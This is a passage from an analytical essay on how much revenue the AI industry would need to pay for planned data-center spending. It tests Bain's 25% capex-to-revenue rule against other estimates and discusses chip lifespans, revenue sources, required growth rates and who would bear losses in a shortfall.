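| 15% | $10 trillion | Computing is a small part of what customers pay for, as it was at Google and Microsoft before the boom |
| 20% | $7.5 trillion | Companies mostly replace old equipment, and it lasts longer than they now expect |
| 25% | $6 trillion | AI resembles AWS in 2023, with high profits and a pause in expansion |
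| 35% | About $4.3 trillion | The industry is still expanding, and other costs are low enough for a third of sales to go into equipment |
| 50% | $3 trillion | Other costs take less than half of sales, or lenders and shareholders keep paying for rapid expansion |

The two lowest ratios are hard to reconcile with record spending in 2031. Meta shows that a ratio of 50% is possible for a few years, but it can pay for data centers with advertising revenue it already had. The most plausible range for the required revenue is therefore roughly $4 trillion to $6 trillion, though it could be higher if cloud providers receive only a small part of what final customers pay.

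Bain expects existing kinds of AI product to earn at most $1.8 trillion a year by 2031, which leaves a revenue gap at every ratio in the table. The gap ranges from $1.2 trillion if the industry spends 50% of its revenue on infrastructure to $8.2 trillion if it spends 15%. To close the gap, the industry would have to spend 83%, about the same share as CreditSights expected Oracle to spend in 2026. Bain's conclusion that AI needs new sources of revenue is therefore much more reliable than its estimate of how much new revenue AI needs.

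### Why the requirement tripled in a year

Bain & Company used the same ratio in a 2025 chapter to calculate that $500 billion of annual spending requires $2 trillion of revenue. The chapter refers to "sustainable ratios of capex to revenue for cloud service providers" but doesn't list the providers or the years it used.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Target year | 2030 | 2031 |
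| Annual capital spending | $500 billion | Up to $1.5 trillion |
| Capex-to-revenue ratio | 25% | 25% |
| Required revenue | $2 trillion | $6 trillion |
| Money Bain could identify | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion |
| Gap | $800 billion | $4.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion |

The required revenue tripled only because the spending estimate tripled, since the ratio between them stayed the same. Bain didn't conclude that data centers had become less profitable or that AI companies needed higher margins.

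Some of the increase in spending may come from a change in scope, because the earlier figure of $500 billion a year may not cover the whole world. Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth* treats it as worldwide spending, but Bain & Company's 2025 announcement puts the world's additional computing needs at 200 GW by 2030. Spending $500 billion a year for five years would come to only $12.5 billion per gigawatt, about a third of the cost in Bain's 2026 model.

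There are two likely explanations. Bain's $500 billion may have covered only the United States, which accounted for half of the 200 GW. That would double the cost to $25 billion per gigawatt, which is low but believable. The worldwide equivalent would be about $1 trillion a year, so the required revenue would have risen from $4 trillion to $6 trillion rather than tripled. Or Bain may have left out the computing hardware, since $12.5 billion per gigawatt is close to JLL's and Epoch AI's figures for everything else. In that case, the full cost was already about $1.6 trillion a year in 2025, and the estimate has hardly changed.

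The two gaps aren't comparable, because Bain calculated them differently. In 2025 it estimated how much money AI's customers could free up. It imagined companies moving their entire budgets for on-premise IT (computers they run themselves) to cloud services. It then added the savings it expected from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support, and research and development, about 20% of the budgets for those functions. The total was $1.2 trillion, $800 billion less than the revenue required.

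Both assumptions were generous. Few companies would move everything to the cloud, and much of the money that did move would pay for ordinary computing, not AI. If customers reinvested all their savings, using AI would also not lower their overall costs. But according to the announcement, the budgets are those of US companies. If the $2 trillion was a worldwide requirement, Bain left out what customers in other countries could pay, which made the gap look larger.

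The chapter describes the savings as going into "capital spending on new data centers", but it compares the total with required revenue. If customers put $1.2 trillion a year into building data centers, they would cover the $500 billion more than twice. Bain must have meant that customers would spend the money on cloud and AI services.

In 2026 Bain instead estimated what AI providers could sell: $200 billion to $400 billion a year of consumer products and $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion of business products. This is a forecast of sales, whereas the 2025 figure was closer to a limit on what customers could afford. Both methods give $1.2 trillion at the low end, but this is a coincidence. Because the methods differ, the more than fivefold growth in the gap doesn't mean that the prospects for AI revenue became five times worse.

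### Does required revenue just follow spending?

The main objection to Bain's method is that required revenue rises automatically with spending. If the hyperscalers doubled their planned spending, the revenue the method requires would also double, even if nothing about AI's customers had changed.

Other spending forecasts can't show how much revenue companies need or will earn. Goldman Sachs models AI capital spending of $765 billion in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion a year, very close to Bain's path. If capital spending is 25% of revenue, $1.6 trillion a year would require $6.4 trillion of revenue. But Goldman Sachs starts from what analysts expect Nvidia to sell to data centers, and states that it isn't trying to forecast AI adoption or demand. Its agreement with Bain is evidence only about how much companies may spend.

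The objection is stronger if spending follows demand. *Same Capex, Different Denominators*, a newsletter article about results for the first quarter of 2026, argues that three of the four largest hyperscalers have a signed contract for every dollar of capex. It cites backlogs of $460 billion at Google Cloud and $392 billion at Microsoft. If companies build only what customers have ordered, they would cut their plans if demand were weak, and neither the $1.5 trillion of spending nor the $6 trillion requirement would arise.

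Contracts offer only limited protection. Bain's ratio implies four dollars of revenue for each dollar of capex, so a dollar of orders covers only a quarter of the requirement, and a company can't cancel the spending on a data center it has already built.

The best answer to the objection is that required revenue should rise with spending, just as a larger mortgage requires a larger income. Open Magazine likewise describes the $6 trillion as the revenue needed to support the investment, not a forecast that the industry will earn it. Bain compares this requirement with a separate estimate of what consumers and businesses will buy, which doesn't rise when a hyperscaler raises its budget. The reasoning would be circular if Bain instead treated high spending as proof that the revenue will come.

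Companies can spend more than the 25% ratio allows in any particular year, for as long as their other businesses, lenders and shareholders cover the difference. At that ratio, the hyperscalers' $780 billion of spending in 2026 would require $3.1 trillion in revenue. AI revenue is far below that, and the companies are still building.

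## Check the answer with other methods

Bain takes a ratio from the past and assumes it will hold. Other analysts start from what a data center costs and work out how much its owner has to charge. Their methods need more assumptions, but each assumption is easier to check.

### Start from the return that owners want

Investors fund a data center only if they expect to earn more than they could elsewhere. In a study published on October 14, 2026, Gartner set the target at a 12% return on invested capital and estimated that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue through 2030 to reach it. According to International Business Times' *The AI Spending Boom Could Come At A Huge Cost* (2026), that sum covers announced capital spending, financing costs and the return itself. Gartner expects the owners to receive at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of at least $4.9 trillion.

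The study covers the whole world. Hong reports that Gartner expects $7.5 trillion of AI capital spending from 2025 through 2030, approaching $2 trillion a year by 2030. Spending $2 trillion a year would be a third more than Bain's upper projection, and it would come a year earlier.

Neither Hong nor International Business Times gives the asset life that Gartner assumed. Adding 12% to $7.5 trillion gives $8.4 trillion, so Gartner may have assumed that owners must earn back everything they spend by the end of 2030. That would be a harsh test, because a data center opened in December 2030 would have to pay for itself within weeks. It would also leave almost nothing for electricity and staff.

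Spreading the cost over the equipment's life can produce a total similar to Gartner's. At a 12% return and a five-year life, owners must earn back 28% of the purchase price each year. If running costs take 40% of revenue, the spending in Gartner's figures would require $6.6 trillion to $9.9 trillion in revenue through 2030, depending on how soon new equipment starts to earn. With a seven-year life, the range is $5.2 trillion to $8.0 trillion. Gartner's total therefore fits a five-year life better than a seven-year one, although other combinations of assumptions could also produce it.

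The 2030 cutoff makes the gap look larger. Equipment bought in 2029 and 2030 will keep earning after that, so some of the missing $4.9 trillion may come later. Gartner itself thinks the 12% return could arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

Gartner's revenue forecast also needs care. Hong puts total revenue from AI software, services and consumer products at $4.4 trillion "by 2030", and reports that no more than 30% of it will go to the underlying infrastructure. But 30% of $4.4 trillion is about $1.3 trillion, far less than $3.6 trillion.

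The figures agree if $4.4 trillion is the revenue for 2030 alone. In its November forecast, Gartner put AI spending outside infrastructure at about $1.2 trillion in 2026 and $1.65 trillion in 2027. Steady growth from there to $4.4 trillion in 2030 would give a five-year total of $12.7 trillion, and 30% of that is $3.8 trillion.

### Build up from a single site

In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, starts from the cost of one campus. A site that draws 200 megawatts costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. That is $41 billion per gigawatt, and he applies this figure to the projects planned across the United States.

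EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) describes a model updated in October. In its central case, companies invest nearly $9 trillion in the United States from 2025 through 2032 and are running 188 GW of additional capacity by the end of that period. Those sites need $3.55 trillion of revenue a year once they are fully operating. The model assumes a 10% return before any borrowing, equipment that lasts six years, and running costs that take half of revenue.

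| Assumptions | Required revenue per year |
|---|---|
| Central case | $3.55 trillion |
| Running costs take two-thirds of revenue | $5.38 trillion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $5.70 trillion |

A simple calculation gives similar results. Over six years at 10%, owners must earn back 23% of the equipment's price each year. For buildings and power systems, assumed to last 20 years, the share is 12%. Applying those shares to $9 trillion of investment gives about $1.75 trillion a year, and doubling that to cover running costs gives $3.5 trillion. If the equipment lasts three years instead of six, the total is $5.6 trillion.

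The running costs in this model are too high for data centers alone. They are half of $3.55 trillion, which across 188 GW is about $9.4 billion per gigawatt a year, roughly 16 times the electricity bill in Epoch AI's cost model. The money must also pay for costs such as developing and selling AI models, so the $3.55 trillion is closer to the revenue of the whole AI industry than to the rent that data center owners collect.

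It also applies only to the United States, where Van Nieuwerburgh expects more new capacity by 2032 than Bain expects in the whole world by 2030. At the same revenue per gigawatt, Bain's 150 GW would require revenue of about $2.8 trillion a year, and JLL's 100 GW about $1.9 trillion.

The September version had a higher requirement, $3.725 trillion, and $10.3 trillion of investment. That investment included money spent before 2033 on sites that would open later, but the October version leaves that spending out.

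### Add up depreciation, interest and running costs

The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz uses a shorter method that anyone can repeat. Tunguz calculates that $431 billion of AI capital expenditure needs $180 billion of revenue a year if the owners want to pay it off in five years, or $276 billion if the chips are obsolete in three. This formula reproduces both results to within $1 billion:

Required revenue = (purchase price ÷ useful life + yearly interest) ÷ share of revenue left after running costs

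Tunguz assumes 5% interest and a 60% gross margin. Companies normally calculate gross margin after depreciation, but the 60% here has to be the margin before depreciation. The table applies the formula to $100 billion of chips.

| Useful life | Depreciation per year | Interest per year | Required revenue per year | Required revenue over the whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $33.3 billion | $5 billion | $63.9 billion | $192 billion |
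| 5 years | $20.0 billion | $5 billion | $41.7 billion | $208 billion |
| 7 years | $14.3 billion | $5 billion | $32.1 billion | $225 billion |

Chips that last seven years need only half as much revenue per year as chips that last three, but slightly more in total, because the owner pays interest for longer.

At these amounts, the owner only breaks even. To make 15 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, the owner of the five-year chips would need about $56 billion in sales a year.

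The same formula can test Bain's figure. If spending rises steadily from $780 billion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2031, companies will buy about $5.9 trillion of infrastructure from 2027 to 2031. With a five-year life for all of it, the owners need about $2.4 trillion of revenue in 2031. (Buildings last longer than five years, so this is somewhat too high.)

Changing the useful life has little effect on that total, which is $2.5 trillion with a three-year life and $2.3 trillion with seven. A shorter life raises the yearly charge on each chip, but fewer years' worth of chips are in service. The useful life has a larger effect on the price of computing. Owners have to earn the total from about $4 trillion of equipment if chips last three years, compared with about $7 trillion if they last seven, so with the shorter life they have to charge about twice as much for the use of each chip.

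### How long AI chips stay useful

Companies choose how many years they depreciate their equipment over, within limits their auditors accept. Most hyperscalers use five years for AI infrastructure, according to Tunguz. *Hyperscaler AI Capex*, an anonymous analysis based on company filings, uses five years for servers and 20 for buildings. At those rates, $350 billion of servers depreciates by $70 billion a year, and $150 billion of buildings by $7.5 billion.

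In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised its estimate from five years to six, according to the research wiki *AI Capex & Datacenters*.

Depreciating $100 billion of chips over six years instead of five lowers the yearly expense from $20 billion to $16.7 billion. This raises reported profit by $3.3 billion a year but adds no cash. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits this way, arguing that the chips last only two to three years.

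The argument for a short life is that new products come out often. Nvidia, for example, aims to release a new chip design every 12 months. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh compared AI hardware with aircraft, which lenders also accept as collateral, and judged that the hardware has a shorter economic life because it can become obsolete quickly.

But an old chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds its running costs. By Epoch AI's figures, $100 billion of computing hardware uses about $2 billion of electricity a year. Rents would have to fall far below the $42 billion a year required from chips with a five-year life before the owner would save money by switching them off.

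This argument is weaker where electricity is scarce. If a site can't get more power, its owner might replace old chips that still make money, because newer ones could make more with the same power.

Rental prices are better evidence than accounting choices of how long GPUs stay useful, because customers actually pay those prices. Oracle has rented out four-year-old GPUs again at higher prices, which suggests a longer life, since chips with a three-year life would already be worthless.

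However, one company's contracts during a shortage aren't enough to answer the question. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that today's scarcity is a weak basis for predicting prices once the data centers now under construction have opened. To earn the same total if rents fall by 20% a year, five-year chips have to bring in $62 billion in their first year, about 50% more than if rents stayed constant.

Five years is a reasonable assumption on this evidence. Three years looks too pessimistic for chips already in use, but nobody has yet seen what happens to rents when supply catches up with demand.

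### The $2.5 trillion problem and 250 million jobs

TechRadar published a much lower figure on October 15, 2026, 11 days after Udinmwen put the required revenue at $6 trillion. In the headline of Collins's report, the figure is a "$2.5 trillion problem" and replacing 250 million jobs is "the only way to ...".

The numbers match those in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (Ivezic, 2026), published on September 26 on PostQuantum.com, a site mostly about quantum computing and security. TechRadar probably got them there. Blake (2026) credits Ivezic by name in *AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs*.

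Ivezic's $2.5 trillion is the yearly revenue that AI firms need to justify today's spending, so it doesn't contradict Bain's figure for 2031. If capital spending were 25% of revenue, the share Bain uses, $2.5 trillion in revenue would correspond to capital spending of $625 billion a year. That is between what the five hyperscalers spent in 2025 and what they plan to spend in 2026.

The number of jobs is much less certain. Blake equates $2.5 trillion with 250 million jobs paying $100,000 each, but those jobs would pay $25 trillion, ten times as much. The missing step is in Ivezic's own summary, which gives the answer as either 25 million or 250 million jobs, depending on how much of AI's value the firms keep:

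Jobs replaced = required revenue ÷ (pay per job × share of the savings that AI firms keep)

If AI firms keep every dollar that employers save on wages, 25 million jobs at $100,000 each are enough. If they keep half, it takes 50 million jobs. If they keep a tenth, it takes 250 million, which is the only one of these figures that Collins's headline uses.

AI firms can't keep everything that employers save on wages, because an employer who saves $100,000 and pays $100,000 for AI gains nothing. They are also unlikely to keep as little as a tenth. At that share, employers would pay $10,000 for work that used to cost them $100,000. Competition between AI labs could push prices that low, but the labs would then have trouble paying for their data centers.

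The formula also assumes that all AI revenue comes from wages that employers no longer pay. Some of it comes from consumers. The investment firm PIMCO calculates that 4.9 billion monthly users paying $20 a month would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year without AI replacing any workers, though that is more than half the world's population. Employers may also pay for AI that helps their staff produce more. If AI saves 250 million people a tenth of their working time, it does the work of 25 million people, but all 250 million may still have jobs.

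Comparing 250 million jobs with the 159 million on US payrolls is misleading too, because AI companies sell to the whole world.

Estimates of AI's potential value at work suggest that AI firms would find it hard to earn $2.5 trillion from labor savings alone. A World Economic Forum article (2026) says that AI could affect $4.5 trillion of US labor value. AI firms would have to keep 56% of that to earn $2.5 trillion from the United States. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey puts the yearly value of cost-effective AI across selected work tasks at $2.52 trillion worldwide, or $1.67 trillion if AI costs 30% more. So AI firms can't keep a larger share simply by raising prices, because many uses would stop being worthwhile.

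### Compare the results

Both sides of the comparison change quickly, as two older estimates show. According to *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, on the investor blog anomalyinvestments, the bank J.P. Morgan calculated that the industry needed $650 billion of new revenue a year to earn a 10% return. The blog put AI revenue at $50 billion to $150 billion a year in the spring of 2026. At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI alone bring in $108 billion a year, about a sixth of that $650 billion.

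When Tunguz made his calculation, AI revenue was $35 billion a year, and he thought it would have to grow fivefold in five years to reach $180 billion. Revenue has grown faster than he expected, and the two labs have already covered 60% of that amount. But the hyperscalers now plan to spend $780 billion in 2026, not the $431 billion in his example. By his formula, that one year of spending requires about $325 billion a year in AI revenue.

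The table lists yearly and cumulative amounts separately. Its yearly figure for Gartner's cumulative requirement is based on the assumption that revenue has to rise in step with the value of the equipment in service.

| Estimate | Whose revenue | Per year | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, 25% rule | Final customers' payments, on the broader reading | Up to $6 trillion in 2031 | – |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, 10% return | US AI industry | $3.55 trillion, once sites built by 2032 are in full operation | – |
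| Ivezic | AI firms | $2.5 trillion, for today's spending | – |
| J.P. Morgan, 10% return | Industry, not specified further | $0.65 trillion | – |
| Gartner, 12% return | Data center owners | About $3 trillion in 2030 | $8.5 trillion through 2030 |
| Tunguz's formula with Bain's spending | Data center owners | About $2.4 trillion in 2031 | – |
| Gartner's forecast of actual revenue | Data center owners | About $1.3 trillion in 2030 | Up to $3.6 trillion through 2030 |

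The two requirements for data center owners, $2.4 trillion and $3 trillion, look much lower than Bain's $6 trillion because customers' money also has to pay for everything else an AI company does. Gartner's 30% limit on the owners' share applies to all AI revenue, including consulting. Services, which need little computing, make up about 45% of what Gartner expects customers to spend on AI outside infrastructure in 2027. If none of the spending on services reaches data centers, the owners' share of the rest could be as high as 55%.

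If the owners' share is 55%, customers would have to spend $4.4 trillion to $5.5 trillion a year on AI products for the owners to get what they need. That is within the $4 trillion to $6 trillion given by plausible versions of Bain's ratio. If the owners' share is lower, customers would have to spend more.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the methods start from similar spending forecasts. Goldman Sachs calls estimates of the AI build-out's eventual size "far more conditional than they appear", and estimates of the required revenue are no more certain than the spending forecasts.

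Today's revenue is far too small for the planned spending under every method. Even J.P. Morgan's requirement, the lowest in the table, is six times the two labs' revenue. Gartner expects customers to spend just $66 billion on rented AI computing in 2027. That figure must leave out a lot, since Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI alone is running at $40 billion a year, but even several times as much would be far short of $2.4 trillion. Bain and Gartner both forecast that revenue around 2030 will be less than half of what the spending requires.

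## Judge where the missing revenue could come from

Bain lists the products and markets that could supply the missing revenue and gives annual figures for most of them in 2031. Dina and 金融界 report the same figures.

| Source of revenue | Bain's estimate for 2031 |
|---|---|
| Consumer AI: subscriptions and advertising | $200 billion to $400 billion |
| Enterprise AI: software development, sales, marketing, customer service and IT | $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion |
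| Chatbots that carry advertisements and replace much of web search | $100 billion to $200 billion, or more |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and other industrial automation | $400 billion |
| Physical AI: simulations, digital twins and robots | $900 billion |
| Products that do not exist yet | No estimate |
| Total of the amounts above | $2.6 trillion to $3.3 trillion |

Consumer and enterprise AI, the existing kinds of product, leave at least $4.2 trillion of the required $6 trillion to find. The three new markets with revenue estimates would bring in another $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. No estimate covers the remaining $2.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion, which is roughly half of the requirement.

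金融界 reports that new products have to fill a gap of about $3 trillion. That amount is what remains after subtracting everything else from $6 trillion, so it is not an estimate of how much such products might sell. If Bain had projected $2 trillion of spending in 2031 instead of $1.5 trillion, the same list would leave a gap of about $5 trillion.

At Bain's 25% ratio, the revenue sources that have estimates would support $650 billion to $825 billion of spending a year, about what the hyperscalers already plan to spend in 2026. The revenue on Bain's list would therefore be enough to keep spending where it is, but not to double it. The shortfall would be smaller if the industry needs only $4 trillion in revenue, the low end of the plausible range. New products would then have to bring in $0.7 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

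### Enterprise and consumer AI

Enterprise AI is the largest item, and a forecast from Oxford Economics broadly supports Bain's estimate for it. If business spending on AI grows steadily between the firm's figures for 2025 and 2035, it will reach about $1.26 trillion in 2031, within Bain's range. But that total includes consultants' fees and some hardware, so AI providers would receive less.

McKinsey estimates that AI is worth $2.52 trillion a year at work, which makes Bain's range look harder to reach. To earn $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, providers would have to keep 40% to 56% of that value. An employer has less reason to reorganize a department around AI if half of the benefit goes to the seller. However, better models could raise the total, and McKinsey didn't include every kind of work.

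Much of the enterprise money would come out of wages. In the overview of its 2026 report, Bain & Company says company budgets are moving from headcount to tokens, the small units of text by which AI labs charge for their models. Whether the money was previously spent on salaries matters for Bain's claim about world growth, though not to data center owners.

Reaching the consumer estimate would take between 830 million and 1.7 billion subscribers paying $20 a month, or fewer if advertising supplies part of the money.

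### Who keeps a 10% saving?

Physical AI is the largest of the new markets, and its $900 billion is the least convincing figure on the list. It includes digital twins, computer copies of a machine or factory that engineers can test changes on. According to 金融界, Bain bases the estimate on the assumption that fewer defects and faster factory start-ups cut the cost of research and manufacturing by 10% in fields such as cars, electronics, semiconductors, aerospace and defense.

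If $900 billion is 10% of those costs, the industries concerned spend about $9 trillion a year on them. The $900 billion then looks like the amount manufacturers would save, and they have no more reason than other employers to pay all their savings to AI companies. AI sellers would earn $450 billion if they received half of the savings, $270 billion at 30%, and $90 billion at 10%.

Competition determines who keeps the rest. A carmaker that has the software before its rivals can hold its prices and earn more on each car. Once every carmaker has it, they are likely to undercut one another and pass the savings to car buyers. Bain & Company makes a similar distinction in its September study of corporate profits, in which companies keep about $1.1 trillion from productivity gains and consumers also gain from better or cheaper products.

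AI sellers could keep a larger share if only one or two of them had robots that worked well. Bain's category also covers robots outside factories, such as in surgery, which could bring in revenue unrelated to manufacturing costs. But only part of a robot's price would go toward data centers, because it also pays for motors, sensors and metal.

### New money and moved money

Bain's estimate for search assumes that AI replaces much of traditional web search, so most of the $100 billion to $200 billion is probably money that advertisers already spend. Bank of America's *Exploring real revenue in AI* describes users moving from browsers to AI apps, which opens search, shopping and advertising technology to new competitors. The bank also expects some additional income, including from subscriptions and from advertisements priced by their results.

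Revenue that moves from an existing product to an AI product counts in full as AI revenue, but it may not add to the money available for data centers. Google already pays for its data centers partly with search advertising revenue. If $50 billion of that advertising moved from Google's search results to its own chatbot, Google would have no more to invest. If the $50 billion went to OpenAI instead, OpenAI could rent more computing, but Google would have less to spend on data centers.

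Bain may also count some advertising twice in its list, because the consumer estimate already includes advertising. Removing the whole search item would lower the total only slightly, to between $2.5 trillion and $3.1 trillion.

The same question applies to self-driving vehicles. Someone who takes a robotaxi instead of an ordinary taxi would have paid a fare anyway. 金融界 reports that Bain expects much of the $400 billion to come from keeping equipment running more of the time and from lower training and operating costs, so part of this estimate may again be customers' savings.

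Revenue from vehicles would also support fewer data centers than the same revenue from chatbots. A robotaxi fare has to cover the car, insurance, charging and cleaning. The car does most of its driving calculations on its own computer, so an extra trip adds little data center work, although training the driving software requires a lot.

Using all of Bain's amounts except the one for physical AI, and guessing that AI sellers receive 30% to 50% of the manufacturers' savings, gives a more cautious total of $2.0 trillion to $2.9 trillion. At the 25% ratio, that would support $490 billion to $710 billion of spending a year, less than the hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

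### Products that do not exist yet

Bain's examples of new products are drugs for rare diseases that are too expensive to develop today, mental health support at any hour, materials for better batteries and chips, and AI that does scientific research on its own, in fields from neuroscience to fusion energy.

Most of these would probably bring in little by 2031. A new medicine usually takes a decade or more to go from laboratory to patients, and the drugmaker keeps most of the sales revenue and might pay an AI company only a small part. Fusion plants are unlikely to sell much electricity in five years. Mental health support could grow faster because it is mostly software, but 金融界 measures the unmet need in billions of dollars, and the gap is in trillions.

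Bain's profit study also looks to a later date, 2035, which is four years after the AI industry is supposed to need its $6 trillion. Bain expects innovation to generate $2.2 trillion of new profit across all industries by then. It also expects $1.3 trillion of existing profit to move between companies.

New products could still bring in revenue that nobody can estimate today. A forecaster in 2007 would have had trouble putting an amount on ride-hailing apps, because the smartphones they needed had only just appeared. But Crawford says the industry needs a wave of innovation far larger than the ones that followed the mobile internet and cloud computing. A plan that relies on this for half of its revenue depends on products nobody can identify yet, and lenders don't usually lend against revenue from such products.

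### How fast revenue would have to grow

At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together bring in $108 billion of revenue a year. The table shows how fast that revenue would have to grow each year to reach each target in five years. The right-hand column starts instead from $200 billion, an assumed figure for the whole industry, including other sellers.

| Target for 2031 | Yearly growth from $108 billion | Yearly growth from $200 billion |
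|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion, Bain's low estimate for existing kinds of product | 62% | 43% |
| $1.8 trillion, Bain's high estimate for them | 76% | 55% |
| $3.3 trillion, everything Bain puts an amount on | 98% | 75% |
| $6 trillion | 123% | 97% |

The second starting point is more realistic, because the two labs share the market with other AI developers and software firms. Carmakers, robot makers and industrial software companies would collect most of the revenue from self-driving vehicles and physical AI. So the industry as a whole could reach every target in the table even if the two labs missed them all.

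Even from the lower starting point, $1.8 trillion doesn't look absurd. Reaching it would take growth of 76% a year, or about 15% a quarter. The two labs' revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026 and more than fivefold over the past year. Two more years at that annual rate would take it past $3 trillion in 2028.

The two labs' revenue almost certainly won't keep growing at the same percentage rate, because that would mean adding more dollars each year. To reach $1.8 trillion, the target for existing products, they would have to add about $775 billion of yearly revenue in the final year alone, seven times what they earn now. To reach $6 trillion, they would have to add $3.3 trillion in that year, as much as Bain's high estimate for all the markets it can put an amount on combined. Reaching the lower target would take several very good years, while reaching $6 trillion would require revenue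 to more than double every year.

### Would the world economy have to grow faster?

Crawford said in a statement that funding AI infrastructure would require about one extra percentage point of world growth each year. Forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can be used to check this. The April edition of its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that world output will rise from $126.3 trillion in 2026 to $158.4 trillion in 2031, at market exchange rates. That is growth of 4.6% a year, including inflation.

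At 5.6% a year, output would reach $166.1 trillion in 2031, or $7.7 trillion more than the IMF expects. The same calculation on today's output gives only about $6 trillion, because today's economy is smaller than the economy of 2031 will be. Adding exactly $6 trillion would take an extra 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, so Crawford's "about 1%" is correct as a round number.

The calculation treats all AI revenue as new output, but some of it could replace existing spending. A company that pays an AI lab instead of a call center may spend no more than before, and world output may not change. If only the missing $4.2 trillion had to be new output, growth would need to be about half a percentage point faster.

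On the other hand, AI sellers keep only part of the value they create. If they keep half, they must create $12 trillion of value to earn $6 trillion. If all of that value were new output, the world economy would have to grow 1.5 percentage points faster each year. One extra percentage point a year is a reasonable middle figure, though Bain may not have reached it this way.

The IMF's optimistic scenario is far below that. In October, the IMF modeled high returns on AI investment, with more construction and larger, earlier productivity gains than in its main forecast. In that scenario, world output in 2029 is 0.6% above the main forecast, or about $0.9 trillion, according to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). An extra percentage point of growth a year from 2027 would put output about 3% above the forecast by 2029, five times as much.

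This comparison is somewhat unfair to Bain. The IMF's main forecast already includes some benefit from AI, so the 0.6% isn't AI's whole contribution, and the largest gains could come after 2029. But *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the main forecast assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate, with the world economy growing 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 after inflation. Crawford's extra point would raise growth in 2027 to 4.4%.

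### The case for strong demand

Optimists can point to revenue growth, order backlogs and the shortage of computing. The shortage is the most convincing of these, because Oracle's customers wouldn't have agreed to pay more for old GPUs if they had found enough computing elsewhere.

Backlogs are weaker evidence because many of the orders come from AI labs, such as OpenAI's order for Azure services. The labs can pay for these orders only if their own customers buy far more AI or investors keep supplying money. An order from a lab therefore mostly shows what the lab expects to sell, so a forecaster who treats the backlog and the labs' growth as separate evidence counts the same expected sales twice.

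Computing can be in short supply now even if, as Crawford says, companies are building AI infrastructure well ahead of demand. Customers are competing for the computing that exists in 2026, while Crawford compares the plans for 2031 with the revenue Bain can identify. Shortages can also end quickly when a lot of new capacity opens at once.

### The case for weak demand

Pessimists expect prices to fall faster than use grows. If prices halved every year, customers would have to use 3.5 times as much AI each year for revenue to grow by 76%. To reach $6 trillion from the two labs' present revenue, use would have to grow about 4.5-fold each year. (The halving is only an example.)

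The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Price cuts slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter, while OpenAI cut its prices and grew faster. But OpenAI also released new models then, so outsiders can't tell how much of its growth came from lower prices.

Falling AI prices hurt the labs more while computing is getting more expensive. Unless a lab's models need less computing for each task, the lab pays more to serve each customer while charging less. It can't do that for long without better models or more money from investors.

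Open models are a related threat. Anyone can download and run one, so a company that finds an open model good enough pays for computing but not for a lab's research or profit. A shift to open models would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI much more than data center owners, who can rent their chips to either kind of user. If open models took over much of the market, customers could also spend far less than Bain's $6 trillion and still pay for the data centers. That figure has to cover everything an AI company does, while data center owners need only about $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year around 2030.

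Slow adoption looks like the more serious problem. Citing Bain's study, webindia123 reports that leading labs are investing up to $9.75 billion in "forward-deployed engineering", sending engineers to work inside a customer's company until its staff can use the product. That equals 9% of the two largest labs' yearly revenue at their latest pace. The spending shows that the labs think customers are worth the effort, but also that many businesses can't put AI to work by themselves.

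Other signs point to slow adoption. Oxford Economics calculated that AI took less than 4% of business technology budgets in 2025. China Securities Journal (中国证券报) reports that studies find large gains on particular tasks but only limited effects in economy-wide data. The IMF wrote in April that AI investment could lead to lasting growth if companies adopt AI faster and become much more productive as a result.

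Investors have so far favored the companies that sell the equipment. According to Bain, the market value of hardware and chip companies grew 24% a year from 2020 to 2026, while that of software companies grew 6%. Software companies would have to collect some of the enterprise revenue in Bain's list. Their slower growth doesn't prove that the revenue won't come, because investors may expect it to go to the labs instead, and the labs were private for most of the period.

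Low adoption also leaves room to grow, so optimists and pessimists can both cite the 4%. But data center owners also depend on when that growth comes. If enterprise revenue reaches $1.4 trillion in 2034 instead of 2031, Bain will have been right about the size of the market, but servers bought in 2027 with a five-year life will have reached the end of that life in 2032, two years before the revenue arrives.

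## Judge what a shortfall would do

The effects of a shortfall would depend on whose money pays for the data centers and how much of the planned spending the builders can still cancel. According to the headline on Udinmwen's article, the AI industry must generate $6 trillion of yearly revenue or "face a major collapse", but milder outcomes are also possible.

### Who pays, and who would lose

| Source of money | Amount in 2026 | Who loses first if demand disappoints |
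|---|---|---|
| Cash from the four largest hyperscalers' businesses | A little under $180 billion in the third quarter | Their shareholders |
| Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds | More than $305 billion expected for the year | Their shareholders, then the bondholders |
| Private credit for chips leased to Anthropic | $71 billion | Junior lenders and any guarantor |
| Google's future leases and similar obligations | $152 billion | Google, as the tenant |
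| Amazon's new investment in Anthropic | Up to $25 billion | Amazon |

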